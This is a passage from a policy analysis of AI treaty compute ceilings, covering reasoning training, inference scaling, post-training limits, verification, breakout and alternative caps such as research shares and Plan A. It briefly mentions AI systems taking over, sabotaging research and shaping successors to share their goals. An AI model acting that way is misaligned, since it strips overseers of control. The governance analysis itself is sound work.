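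Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several models and tests, the central estimate is that the improvement equals about a tenfold increase in training compute, within a range from no gain to a hundredfold.

Only part of this gain comes from the extra training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning, which lets Epoch AI separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of running the model longer. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. The long answers used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The comparison assumes that the model is an earlier Claude with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has only hinted at.

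The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved. Mathematics and programming improved most, probably because a computer can check the answers and so give the model a clear signal to learn from. Governments still have reason to worry about hacking, because a computer can also check whether an attack on a test system worked.

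### Post-training's share of compute in 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of a frontier model's training compute. That pace could not last, because if reasoning training started at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal, and further growth at that rate would require much larger clusters.

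No leading company has published the split between pre-training and post-training for its 2026 models, and the evidence about OpenAI is indirect. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The summary predicted that GPT-6 would reverse this drop in compute, and SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training. Post-training's share may therefore have fallen back at the frontier.

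The clearest published figure comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters on each token. If Moonshot trained it on at least as many tokens as its predecessor, about 15.5 trillion, the rule of six gives at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the other 15 percent is that original training, Cursor added at least 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 170 times what the MIRI draft would allow.

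A rule that counts only pre-training would miss most of the work behind some current models. Even a rule that adds pre-training and post-training together counts a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, though reasoning training has recently added much more capability per FLOP.

### Running a model for longer

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that longer running could defeat compute thresholds altogether. The argument has three premises:

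1. Letting a model work longer on a task can improve its performance as much as further training would. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training.
2. Developers can increase inference enormously. OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.
3. The thresholds count only the compute that goes into training.

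A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference could therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (10^24 × 10^(0.7 × 4) ≈ 6 × 10^26). A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would permit the first model, even though training the second would exceed the limit several hundredfold.

For a few important questions, the extra inference takes little compute. Microsoft's phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. An answer 10,000 times longer than a normal one of 1,000 tokens would be 10 million tokens and take 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 running at its rated speed would finish in less than five minutes, although in practice it would take considerably longer. Doing this for every question from millions of users would be prohibitively expensive, but someone designing a weapon may have only a few hundred questions.

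The weak premise is that developers can use so much inference productively. Ord grants that many methods reach a plateau where more inference does not help, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Researchers have to find ways past each plateau, though Ord thought in early 2025 that they were doing so very quickly.

### A test on public results

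Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument during a fellowship with MIRI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) combines published test results, including the number of tokens each model produced, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It sorts the results into bands by tokens and training compute, then averages the ten best scores in each band.

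Scores levelled off at high token counts for models released in every half-year period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The best results therefore needed both a lot of training compute and a lot of tokens, and Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds on training compute are still useful.

The main estimate is that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. The numbers printed beside this estimate give a lower ratio. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300, which is a ratio of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla says the 1.4 comes from these numbers, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Both ratios fall within an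 older estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of one to two orders of magnitude.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between parameters and data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. The 14-fold increase in tokens would then be only a 4.6-fold increase in FLOP, so substituting inference for training would take less additional inference compute than either published figure implies.

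An exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute is also consistent with Ord's rule of thumb, which is that one order of inference is worth about 0.7 orders of training (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). At that rate, 10,000 times the inference compute would raise a 10^24 FLOP model to the level of one trained with about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. At a rate of 1.2 orders, it would reach the level of 2 × 10^27 FLOP or more. Only the plateau prevents gains this large, so the case for the ceiling depends on the plateau staying where it is.

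Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models generally keep improving up to higher token counts than older ones before levelling off. There is too little data to show whether the exchange rate between training compute and compute used to run the model is changing. Some of the levelling off may come from the tests, since no model can score above 100 percent.

A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a better reason for confidence in the ceiling. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a hard scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. If this pattern holds, running small models longer will help least on the hard problems that matter most for safety. The evidence is limited,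 however, because it covers only two models, and each model's gain from extra tokens was estimated from just two effort settings.

The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many separate attempts and a program keeps the best. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system. Its version with 300 million parameters solved more problems with a million attempts per problem than its version with 9 billion parameters did with a thousand, though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that estimates based on reasoning effort may understate the returns to inference because they mostly leave out such methods.

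### Training on the results of long runs

Ord's other argument is that developers can use inference to train better models. If a model gives better answers when run for longer, a developer can train a new model to give those answers immediately. The new model should do better still when it is run for longer, and its answers can train the next. If each round improves the model, capability rises without a larger pre-training run.

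DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did this with the board game Go. In each round, two copies of the model played 25,000 games, searching through thousands of continuations before every move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen. Within 72 hours it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it stopped improving. By then it played about as well as a human professional when it didn't search, and far better than any human when it did.

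Go has a definite winner, so every game gave the model a reliable signal. Ord doesn't claim that the method will work as well for language models, where it could stall quickly or succeed only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for such a loop in place but no direct evidence that one is running. Models are becoming smaller for the compute spent on them, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of completing a standard set of tests at a given score has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates a much slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Either rate would make good training data much cheaper to generate, but to tell whether models trained on that data keep improving round after round, outsiders would need to see a company's successive models and what it trained them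 on.

A low ceiling would constrain this loop more than it would constrain running models longer, because each round includes some training. But the step that takes the most compute, generating the answers, is inference, and the MIRI draft's FLOP limits don't mention inference. To stop the loop, inspectors would have to refuse to approve the method.

### Models that already exist

A ceiling on new training also leaves existing models in use, including those whose parameters are public. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best public model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could keep improving its tools and the programs that direct it while the ceiling lasted.

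OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows what many copies of a strong model can do. Mathematicians had worked for about 90 years on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down in this way. The agents were copies of an internal model and could run code and read a stored version of the internet. Another OpenAI model then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

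The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, or 13 million each. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If the model uses a trillion parameters on each token, writing those tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the MIRI ceiling. The text the agents read would have added to this, but none of this computation would count as training.

This example doesn't show that a model trained below the ceiling could have done the same. The model was more capable than any OpenAI had released, and its training compute was probably far above 10^24 FLOP. It was also still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version during the effort. Staff also guided the work by passing useful ideas between groups and giving the agents a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller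 group on the full problem, so it is unclear how much the other 9,900 agents contributed. The example matters for a treaty because a state could keep a similarly capable model trained before the ceiling took effect and use it in the same way afterwards.

### Limiting post-training

The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers the gains that take the most compute. It would have stopped DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would forbid training on cleaned papers and on a larger model's explanations, if each took the share of the original training compute that Davidson and colleagues estimate. Training a verifier and training the model to use tools would stay under the ceiling, and better prompts and programs need no training.

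Most ordinary users would not notice the limit. By the rule of six, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on 41 billion tokens, and a law firm adapting the model to its own documents might need only a few hundred million tokens. The limit would hurt companies that build products by heavily retraining another developer's model, as Cursor does, and their customers, who would lose cheaper alternatives to the largest developers' models.

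Researchers disagree about how much capability a limit on post-training would hold back. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. On that estimate, a company that had to cut its reinforcement learning a hundredfold could make up the loss by running the model ten times as long. Epoch AI objects that Ord inferred the rate largely from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. It also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before, however long they ran. The best argument for limiting post-training is that it would keep old models from acquiring those abilities.

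The limit would be hard to check. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the 16 chips that anyone may keep undeclared would perform 10^23 FLOP in 72 days. Medium-sized models would fit easily in those chips' memory during training, but the largest would not. Reinforcement learning would take much longer on the same chips, because they would spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses them inefficiently.

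That inefficiency also makes declared sites harder to monitor. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's rated speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At 5 percent, 10^23 FLOP would keep about 260 H100s busy for 90 days. At 25 percent, the same chips would perform five times as much computation in the same time. An inspector who knew only how many chips were running and for how long could not tell whether the operator had kept to the limit.

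Scher and colleagues want chip monitoring to begin by distinguishing training from inference on existing models. Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction, because a site approved for inference could generate a model's attempts at problems for use in training elsewhere, as INTELLECT-2's contributors did. The slow cables meant to prevent training at such a site would not stop this. Inspectors would need to know where the model's outputs went as well as what the chips were doing.

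Negotiators could instead lower the main ceiling to allow for later gains, which Ruiloba Portilla suggests may be necessary. To offset a tenfold gain from reasoning, they would have to lower a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to 10^23, which would be even harder to police, so this correction is practical only for the high ceilings.

### Limiting the speed of running

Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would limit inference by banning computing speeds above 10^20 and 10^19 FLOP/s respectively. The Navier–Stokes effort gives some idea of what these limits would stop. OpenAI executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it cost $3 million and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that would pay for about 17,000 H100s over 88 hours, running at a combined 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This would exceed the limit in *A Narrow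 Path* but be about a sixth of Aguirre's.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but a developer could comply with either limit by working more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, the same computation would take 37 days instead of 88 hours. A speed limit gives people more time to notice what an AI system is doing and respond, which would help if the system were acting quickly in the world. It does much less to prevent a dangerous discovery.

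The effect on ordinary use depends on what counts as one system. The Omaha site described earlier has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the limit applied to everything a site runs, Google could use only half of the site's computing power under Aguirre's cap and a twentieth under the cap in *A Narrow Path*, even if the chips were only answering millions of unrelated questions.

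Aguirre's definition in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human avoids most of this problem. It counts the compute that contributes to each output and divides it by the time between outputs. Two customers' conversations have no effect on each other, so they would count separately, while 10,000 agents exchanging results would count together. For a model running steadily, Aguirre would use the speed of the whole cluster as a shortcut, but for a large public service this would bring the problem back.

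The definition is much harder to check than the speed of a cluster. Under Aguirre's plan, chips in clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would report their activity to a remote "governor" and need its permission to continue. That could enforce a limit on each cluster, but it would not reveal whether copies of a model in different clusters were working together. Cooperating agents need little bandwidth. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or eight to nine a second. Even at 100 kilobytes per message, an ordinary internet connection could carry this traffic, which would be less than a megabyte a second. Inspectors would have to trace the messages between copies of the model to tell such a project from thousands of separate customers, and the same chips handle the public's private conversations.

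## Whether a compute ceiling forbids the right thing

States that adopted a compute ceiling would give up large training runs, although what they fear is a dangerous AI system. The argument for banning one to prevent the other runs as follows, with C as the ceiling in FLOP:

1. The aim is that nobody builds a catastrophically dangerous AI system.
2. With the methods available, nobody can build such a system using less than C FLOP.
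3. The parties to the agreement keep every training run below C.
4. So nobody builds such a system.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions: that no dangerous system already exists when the agreement takes effect, and that states outside the agreement cannot build one. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous system did already exist, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement, and would let the parties go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project working towards superintelligence.

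A ceiling of C FLOP would not be enough, even with perfect compliance, if someone could build a dangerous system with less compute. Nobody has ruled this out for any value of C, and MIRI calls its own choice a gamble. The main evidence against this possibility is that the many models trained below 10^24 FLOP with existing methods have not caused a catastrophe.

The answer also depends on which catastrophe the parties have in mind. Scher and colleagues want to prevent AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A much less capable model might help a novice make a pathogen that kills a great many people. A ceiling low enough to prevent superintelligence could therefore still be too high to prevent a man-made pandemic.

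### Dangerous models below the line

Hooker's main objection to compute thresholds is that FLOP measure the arithmetic that goes into a model but not how it behaves. A threshold would treat two models that took the same number of FLOP as equally risky, even if only one had safety training. Hooker compares this to the Soviet five-year plans, which set targets for the quantity of goods and produced many that people immediately threw away.

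Dangerous models trained below the ceiling undermine a ban. Hooker points to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, where the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Part of that rise came from more compute, because developers trained small models on far more text. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six, which is not far below MIRI's ceiling. But part also came from better data and methods, and a compute ceiling does not capture those gains.

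Hooker expects a larger break at some point. Today's neural networks learn inefficiently, and use much of the compute in a large run to learn rare facts and patterns. A new design that learned these with less compute could make any existing threshold irrelevant, much as deep networks overturned earlier expectations about scale after 2012.

One participant in the online discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden design improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. That is a fair point about the past, when leading researchers could usually get more chips. A ceiling would prevent that, so they would have much more reason to look for such a design.

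A commenter on MIRI's reasoning considers the extreme case of a superintelligence that takes only 10^20 FLOP to train, or about 27 hours on one H100. The commenter thinks this is possible but concludes that nobody could enforce a ban on such small runs, so a plan should not depend on one. If superintelligence does turn out to need so little compute, lowering the ceiling would not help, and neither would most other limits on hardware.

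*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) criticises the premise on other grounds. Many governments' rules are based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs are the way to more advanced AI, while companies have turned to methods such as reasoning at inference time. Caputo wrote when some people thought that larger pre-training runs had stopped producing much better models. But even if larger runs still help, the premise is false if a model trained below C can become dangerous when it runs for long enough.

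Specialised models are another possible exception. Biological models typically need much less compute than language models. Hooker reports that by mid-2024 xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, had used about six times the compute of the American executive order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations, and that many others were within a factor of ten of that threshold. At about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, xTrimoPGLM would still be under the lowest proposed treaty ceiling.

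These models are weak evidence of danger, though. Hooker says they did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier generations, and concludes that the 10^23 threshold may have been too low. That assessment dates from 2024 and doesn't rule out a more dangerous biological model at the same scale. A separate biological threshold is also easy to avoid, because a developer can keep biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a science model from Meta, can work with biological sequences but was trained mostly on other data, so it would probably have been subject to the much higher general threshold.

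A protein model is not really a counterexample to the MIRI draft, because it can't plan the destruction of humanity or anything else. It is a problem for anyone who hopes that a compute ceiling would also prevent biological attacks. Preventing those would take other measures, such as controls on dangerous training data or checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

### Safety margins, research limits and filters

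The usual reply to uncertainty about C is to set the ceiling low. How much this helps depends on how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the compute needed for a superintelligence lies between 10^22 and 10^30 FLOP, with an equal chance for each of the eight factors of ten in that range. (This is an illustration, not a published estimate.) Five of the eight lie below a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, so the chance that a permitted run could be enough is about 63 percent. Lowering the ceiling to 10^24 FLOP reduces that chance to 25 percent.

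That is a large improvement, but it would not last if methods kept getting better. If they improved threefold a year, the whole range would move down by a factor of ten about every two years, and the 25 percent would rise to 37.5 percent after two years and 50 percent after four. Someone with a narrower range centred on 10^29 would consider both ceilings safe for a long time, and nobody has the data to settle which range is right.

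MIRI distinguishes two aims that a margin could serve. One is to keep everybody below the best existing models, which might suit people worried about jobs, because even a slightly better model could eliminate some jobs. The other, which is MIRI's own, is only to prevent unacceptably dangerous AI. MIRI hopes that the danger lies some way above the current frontier, but recommends staying below the frontier because it can't tell how far.

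Research limits address a different weakness, that the argument for the ceiling holds only "with the methods available." If methods stay as they are, a C that was safe on the first day remains safe. But states can watch chips much more easily than ideas. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, considers this one of the main barriers to a lasting agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

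The third reply is to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models officials examine. Hooker's own proposal is similar. Regulators would rank models on an index combining compute, general performance and tests for specific risks, then audit the top 5 to 10 percent each year. The cutoff would adjust automatically, as the EU's poverty line does when median income changes. Such an index would be poorly suited to a ban, because a fixed share of developers would always be in violation.

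The MIRI draft uses compute as a filter only below the ceiling. During a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, officials may ask for copies of the unfinished model and can order a pause if they see worrying capabilities or behaviour. A dangerous model in that range would therefore not be lawful just because it was small. But safety would depend on officials recognising the danger in time, which the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

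### A device, a material and a step in manufacturing

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its parties from having a finished nuclear device, and bars the states that have nuclear weapons from passing them on. Uranium and plutonium remain lawful, but under Article III, states may supply such material, and the equipment for producing it, to states without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can account for the material.

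The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses a numerical threshold, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. That figure is a proxy, like a FLOP total, but it comes from the physics of a weapon that states have already built and tested.

A compute ceiling bans training runs above a certain size, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until its training is over. The ceiling resembles a limit on how much uranium a state may enrich, set before anyone knew whether a bomb would take one kilogram or a thousand tonnes. Such a rule could still be wise, but a state that broke it would have a better excuse than one caught with a bomb, because it could say that its model was harmless and might well be right.

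Scher and colleagues also point out that the nuclear treaty limits an existing threat, whereas their treaty is meant to prevent one from arising. As a precedent for banning a technology early, they cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol defines the weapon by its purpose and sets no limit on a laser's power. It doesn't prevent a state from testing such a weapon.

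The AI agreement would also have to work better than the nuclear treaty has. Many people credit that treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. But Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence anywhere comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They therefore require each party to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent the development of superintelligence in states outside the agreement.

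Their draft combines the two kinds of prohibition. Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence "by any means" and does not mention FLOP. Article IV sets the training limits. A clause in Article II connects the two by presuming that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to develop superintelligence.

Under the clause in the MIRI draft, inspectors who find an unauthorised run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP have to establish only its size and the lack of permission. The intent to build superintelligence is then presumed. Singapore's drug law similarly presumes that a person with more than 2 grams of pure heroin intends to sell it, but the accused can try to prove otherwise. The MIRI clause has no such exception. A hospital consortium that exceeded the limit without permission would be treated as having tried to build superintelligence, and its government would be held responsible.

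This is harsh, but an honest developer can avoid the presumption by applying for an exemption. The clause does not help with a dangerous model trained with less than the permitted compute. Building a superintelligence with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would violate Article I, but if the run had approval and used approved methods, the other parties would have no agreed evidence of a violation until the system acted.

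### Four hard cases

Four cases bring out how much depends on the choice of what to forbid.

The first is a harmless medical model that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, perhaps because it learns from an enormous number of scans. A ceiling of 10^24 forbids it. The developer could apply for one of the MIRI draft's exceptions, but this would delay the model, and the United States or China might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A ceiling of 10^27 would allow the model without an exception.

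A ceiling alone permits a model that takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and can do the work of an AI research team. This is probably the most serious gap, because such a model could find methods that make the ceiling obsolete. Under the MIRI draft, its developer would need approval for the training, and the ban on AI research would restrict what anyone could use it for. A state that secretly used the model for AI research would be breaking that ban, which is the part of the agreement that is hardest for outsiders to check.

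In the third case, a thief has a copy of an existing frontier model. Copying a file takes no training, so a ceiling on new runs would not stop it. The thief could also train the stolen model further with up to 10^23 FLOP and stay within the MIRI draft's limits, though a run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft would forbid possession of the copy, but the copy would be hard to find. Preventing the theft is more practical. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies secure their critical software against people and AI systems, inside and outside the company, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

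The last case is a state that keeps 100,000 H100s in declared data centres, idle or serving customers, and plans to leave the agreement when it suits. The state complies with the ceiling until it starts a training run. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, its chips would then reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and 10^26 in twelve days.

Arms control specialists call such a dash for a forbidden capability "breakout". To slow it, the MIRI draft would gather chips at declared sites, where other states could disable them more easily, and would let the Executive Council cap the yearly production of new chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would give much more warning, since a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They let the chips remain because people could use them to run existing models, but this means the other parties might have only days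 to respond to a breach.

### Banning superintelligence, capability or risk

An agreement could ban superintelligence by name. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would most directly target what its supporters fear. It would not restrict the medical model, and developers could not get around it by changing their training methods.

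A ban on superintelligence by name would be hard to enforce. Nobody could safely test for superintelligence, so a government could say that its project was an ordinary research assistant, and its rivals would have to prove that it intended to build something more. Such a ban would also allow every step before the last one. Article I of the MIRI draft therefore covers activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, a phrase that needs the FLOP limits to give it a definite meaning.

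A capability limit would instead be set at a testable ability, such as completing a month of AI research without help. MIRI would prefer this if anyone could predict a model's abilities before training. Testing the model often during training would partly solve this problem, because the developer could stop soon after the model crossed the limit. This works if abilities appear gradually and the tests reveal them. Hooker reports that programming ability has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, which is encouraging for a limit on AI research ability. Other abilities have been much more erratic.

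The parties would also have to agree on the tests and on who could run them. A state would learn a lot about a rival's best model from testing it, and a developer who wanted to continue training would have a reason to hide what the model could do. A capability limit would catch the small research model that a compute ceiling misses, but perhaps only after it existed and somebody could copy it.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, considers capability, like compute, a stand-in for risk. Ideally, it would have the United States limit risk directly, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. A rule might require each company to keep the risk of existential catastrophe it imposes below 1 percent a month. Companies could then choose how to comply. They might agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient, which neither a compute ceiling nor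 a capability limit would reward. They could also go ahead with a more capable model if they had strong evidence that it was safe.

Under the example limit of 1 percent a month, a company could impose a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12) and 45 percent over five years. A lasting rule would have to be far stricter, and assessors would find it even harder to tell 0.01 percent from 0.02 percent than to tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

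The AI Futures Project accepts that such assessments are subjective and so more open to abuse or incompetence by a government. The problem would be worse between rival states. American and Chinese assessors could both judge the same model honestly and still differ by a factor of 100, far more than they could differ over the number of chips in a building.

### Limiting the research

Other proposals restrict the work of improving models rather than the models themselves. One is the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal for minimum shares of compute. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results of their safety work. Auditors would then not have to judge which work was really about safety, because a company would gain little from hiding a valuable discovery in research that its competitors could read.

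*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November proposal from the same group, turns this into a cap on capabilities research. That includes experimenting with better methods, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. In the proposal's example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to such research and 19 percent to customers. Under the cap, it would reduce the research and shift the freed compute to customers, safeguards and safety research.

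They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

A cap on the share of a company's compute used for research can allow much larger runs than a ceiling on FLOP. If a company has 500,000 H100s, 15 percent of them could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, some 600 times the MIRI ceiling. The research compute allowed also grows as the company buys chips. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute about fourfold, but if the company's total compute doubled every year, research compute would return to its old level in a little over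 two years. However, a share cap also limits the many small experiments that new methods come from, which a ceiling on single runs does not cover.

To check compliance with the cap, companies would log every job on their chips, sort them using AI and human judgement, and publish the totals, for instance every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the totals. Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities research is hard to define, with many borderline cases. A company could mislabel research as safety work or use computers the audit doesn't cover.

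According to the proposal's own website, the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even against companies trying hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent might really be using 21. Two American companies could probably accept that error. But the United States and China would have to let foreign auditors read their leading laboratories' job logs, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

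In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), felipecalerof would also rather have several layers of limits on research compute, and a tax on deploying models above a certain capability, than a pause. The post argues that the aim should be to give people as much time as possible when AI reaches the critical levels of capability, and that a pause doesn't do this. A compute ceiling well below the frontier has the same weakness if it can hold for only a few years, because those years may run out before the dangerous period begins.

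In August, the AI Futures Project also proposed limiting which models companies may use to automate AI research. Its best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months before anyone uses it this way. A company could offer a model completed in January to customers at once, but could not use it to help build its successor until October. The delay would slow the feedback loop and postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to share their goals.

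Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads suggest that a lag like this could matter a great deal. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. With a nine-month lag, staff in August would have had to use models completed by November 2025, which were older than the newest ones available in February. The share might still have risen somewhat, because people also learn to get more out of the models they have.

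This limit directly covers a small model that can automate AI research, however much compute its training took. But enforcing it requires knowing what people ask a model to do, and much AI research looks like ordinary programming. Because every model becomes usable after nine months, the limit would be a reasonable basis for slowing AI development but a poor one for a long halt.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, favours rules that take effect only if the automation of AI research goes far enough. Governments would choose thresholds in advance, and companies that crossed them would have to move compute to other uses. IFP also proposes 23 preparatory measures, starting with more public information about how far companies have automated their AI research. This approach does little harm if the danger never appears, but it depends on governments keeping to a plan when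 breaking it would be most profitable.

### Limiting the chips

A limit on chips restricts the hardware and leaves open what anyone does with it. Inspectors could count chips without reading code or deciding where one training run ends. Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on making new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring the factories proved impossible. Such a ban would do more to guard against breakout than any limit on training, particularly if states also destroyed the chips they already had.

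Making states give up chips would burden everyone who uses AI. A hospital that only wanted to run an existing model would compete for the same scarce chips as a laboratory training a new one. Hidden chips would also matter more. A secret stock of 100,000 H100s is about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch AI counts, but it would be the largest cluster in the world if other states had given up their chips.

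The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in summer 2026, combines several of these limits. Under Plan A, which it recommends, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles: to prohibit rapid, AI-driven leaps in AI research, publish the research done at frontier training centres, let many companies in many countries reach similar levels, and make progress reversible. The list does not include a ceiling on the FLOP in a training run.

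Plan A would therefore cap the pace of progress. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, development would pause at AI that outperforms the top human experts, and a cap-and-trade scheme for compute would limit growth to one doubling a year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, governments trace 98.5 percent of AI chips and move them to licensed, inspected data centres. The missing 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's current count would be about 300,000 chips, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in 39 days, and the world will have many more chips by 2029.

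Plan A allows a large build-up of hardware, which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers the plan's main danger. Software progress pauses from about 2030, but total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems could improve one another with 10,000 times the hardware they would have had at the start. To guard against this, Plan A would give each side kill switches for the other's new data centres, so that a collapse would destroy the compute built since the deal. The plan's safety therefore depends heavily on whether the switches would work and whether a government would use them during a crisis.

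In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter would prefer that governments instead severely restrict the supply of compute and expect methods to keep improving, only more slowly. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach avoids Forethought's problem, but a small hidden cluster would become more dangerous every year as methods improved.

Another commenter would restrict publication, objecting that data-centre controls won't save anyone if researchers remain free to publish a much more efficient method. Plan A instead requires openness, so that outsiders can check for dangerous work. A third participant points out that secrecy would not stabilise a deal either, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could run it in secret and would have to trust the other not to.

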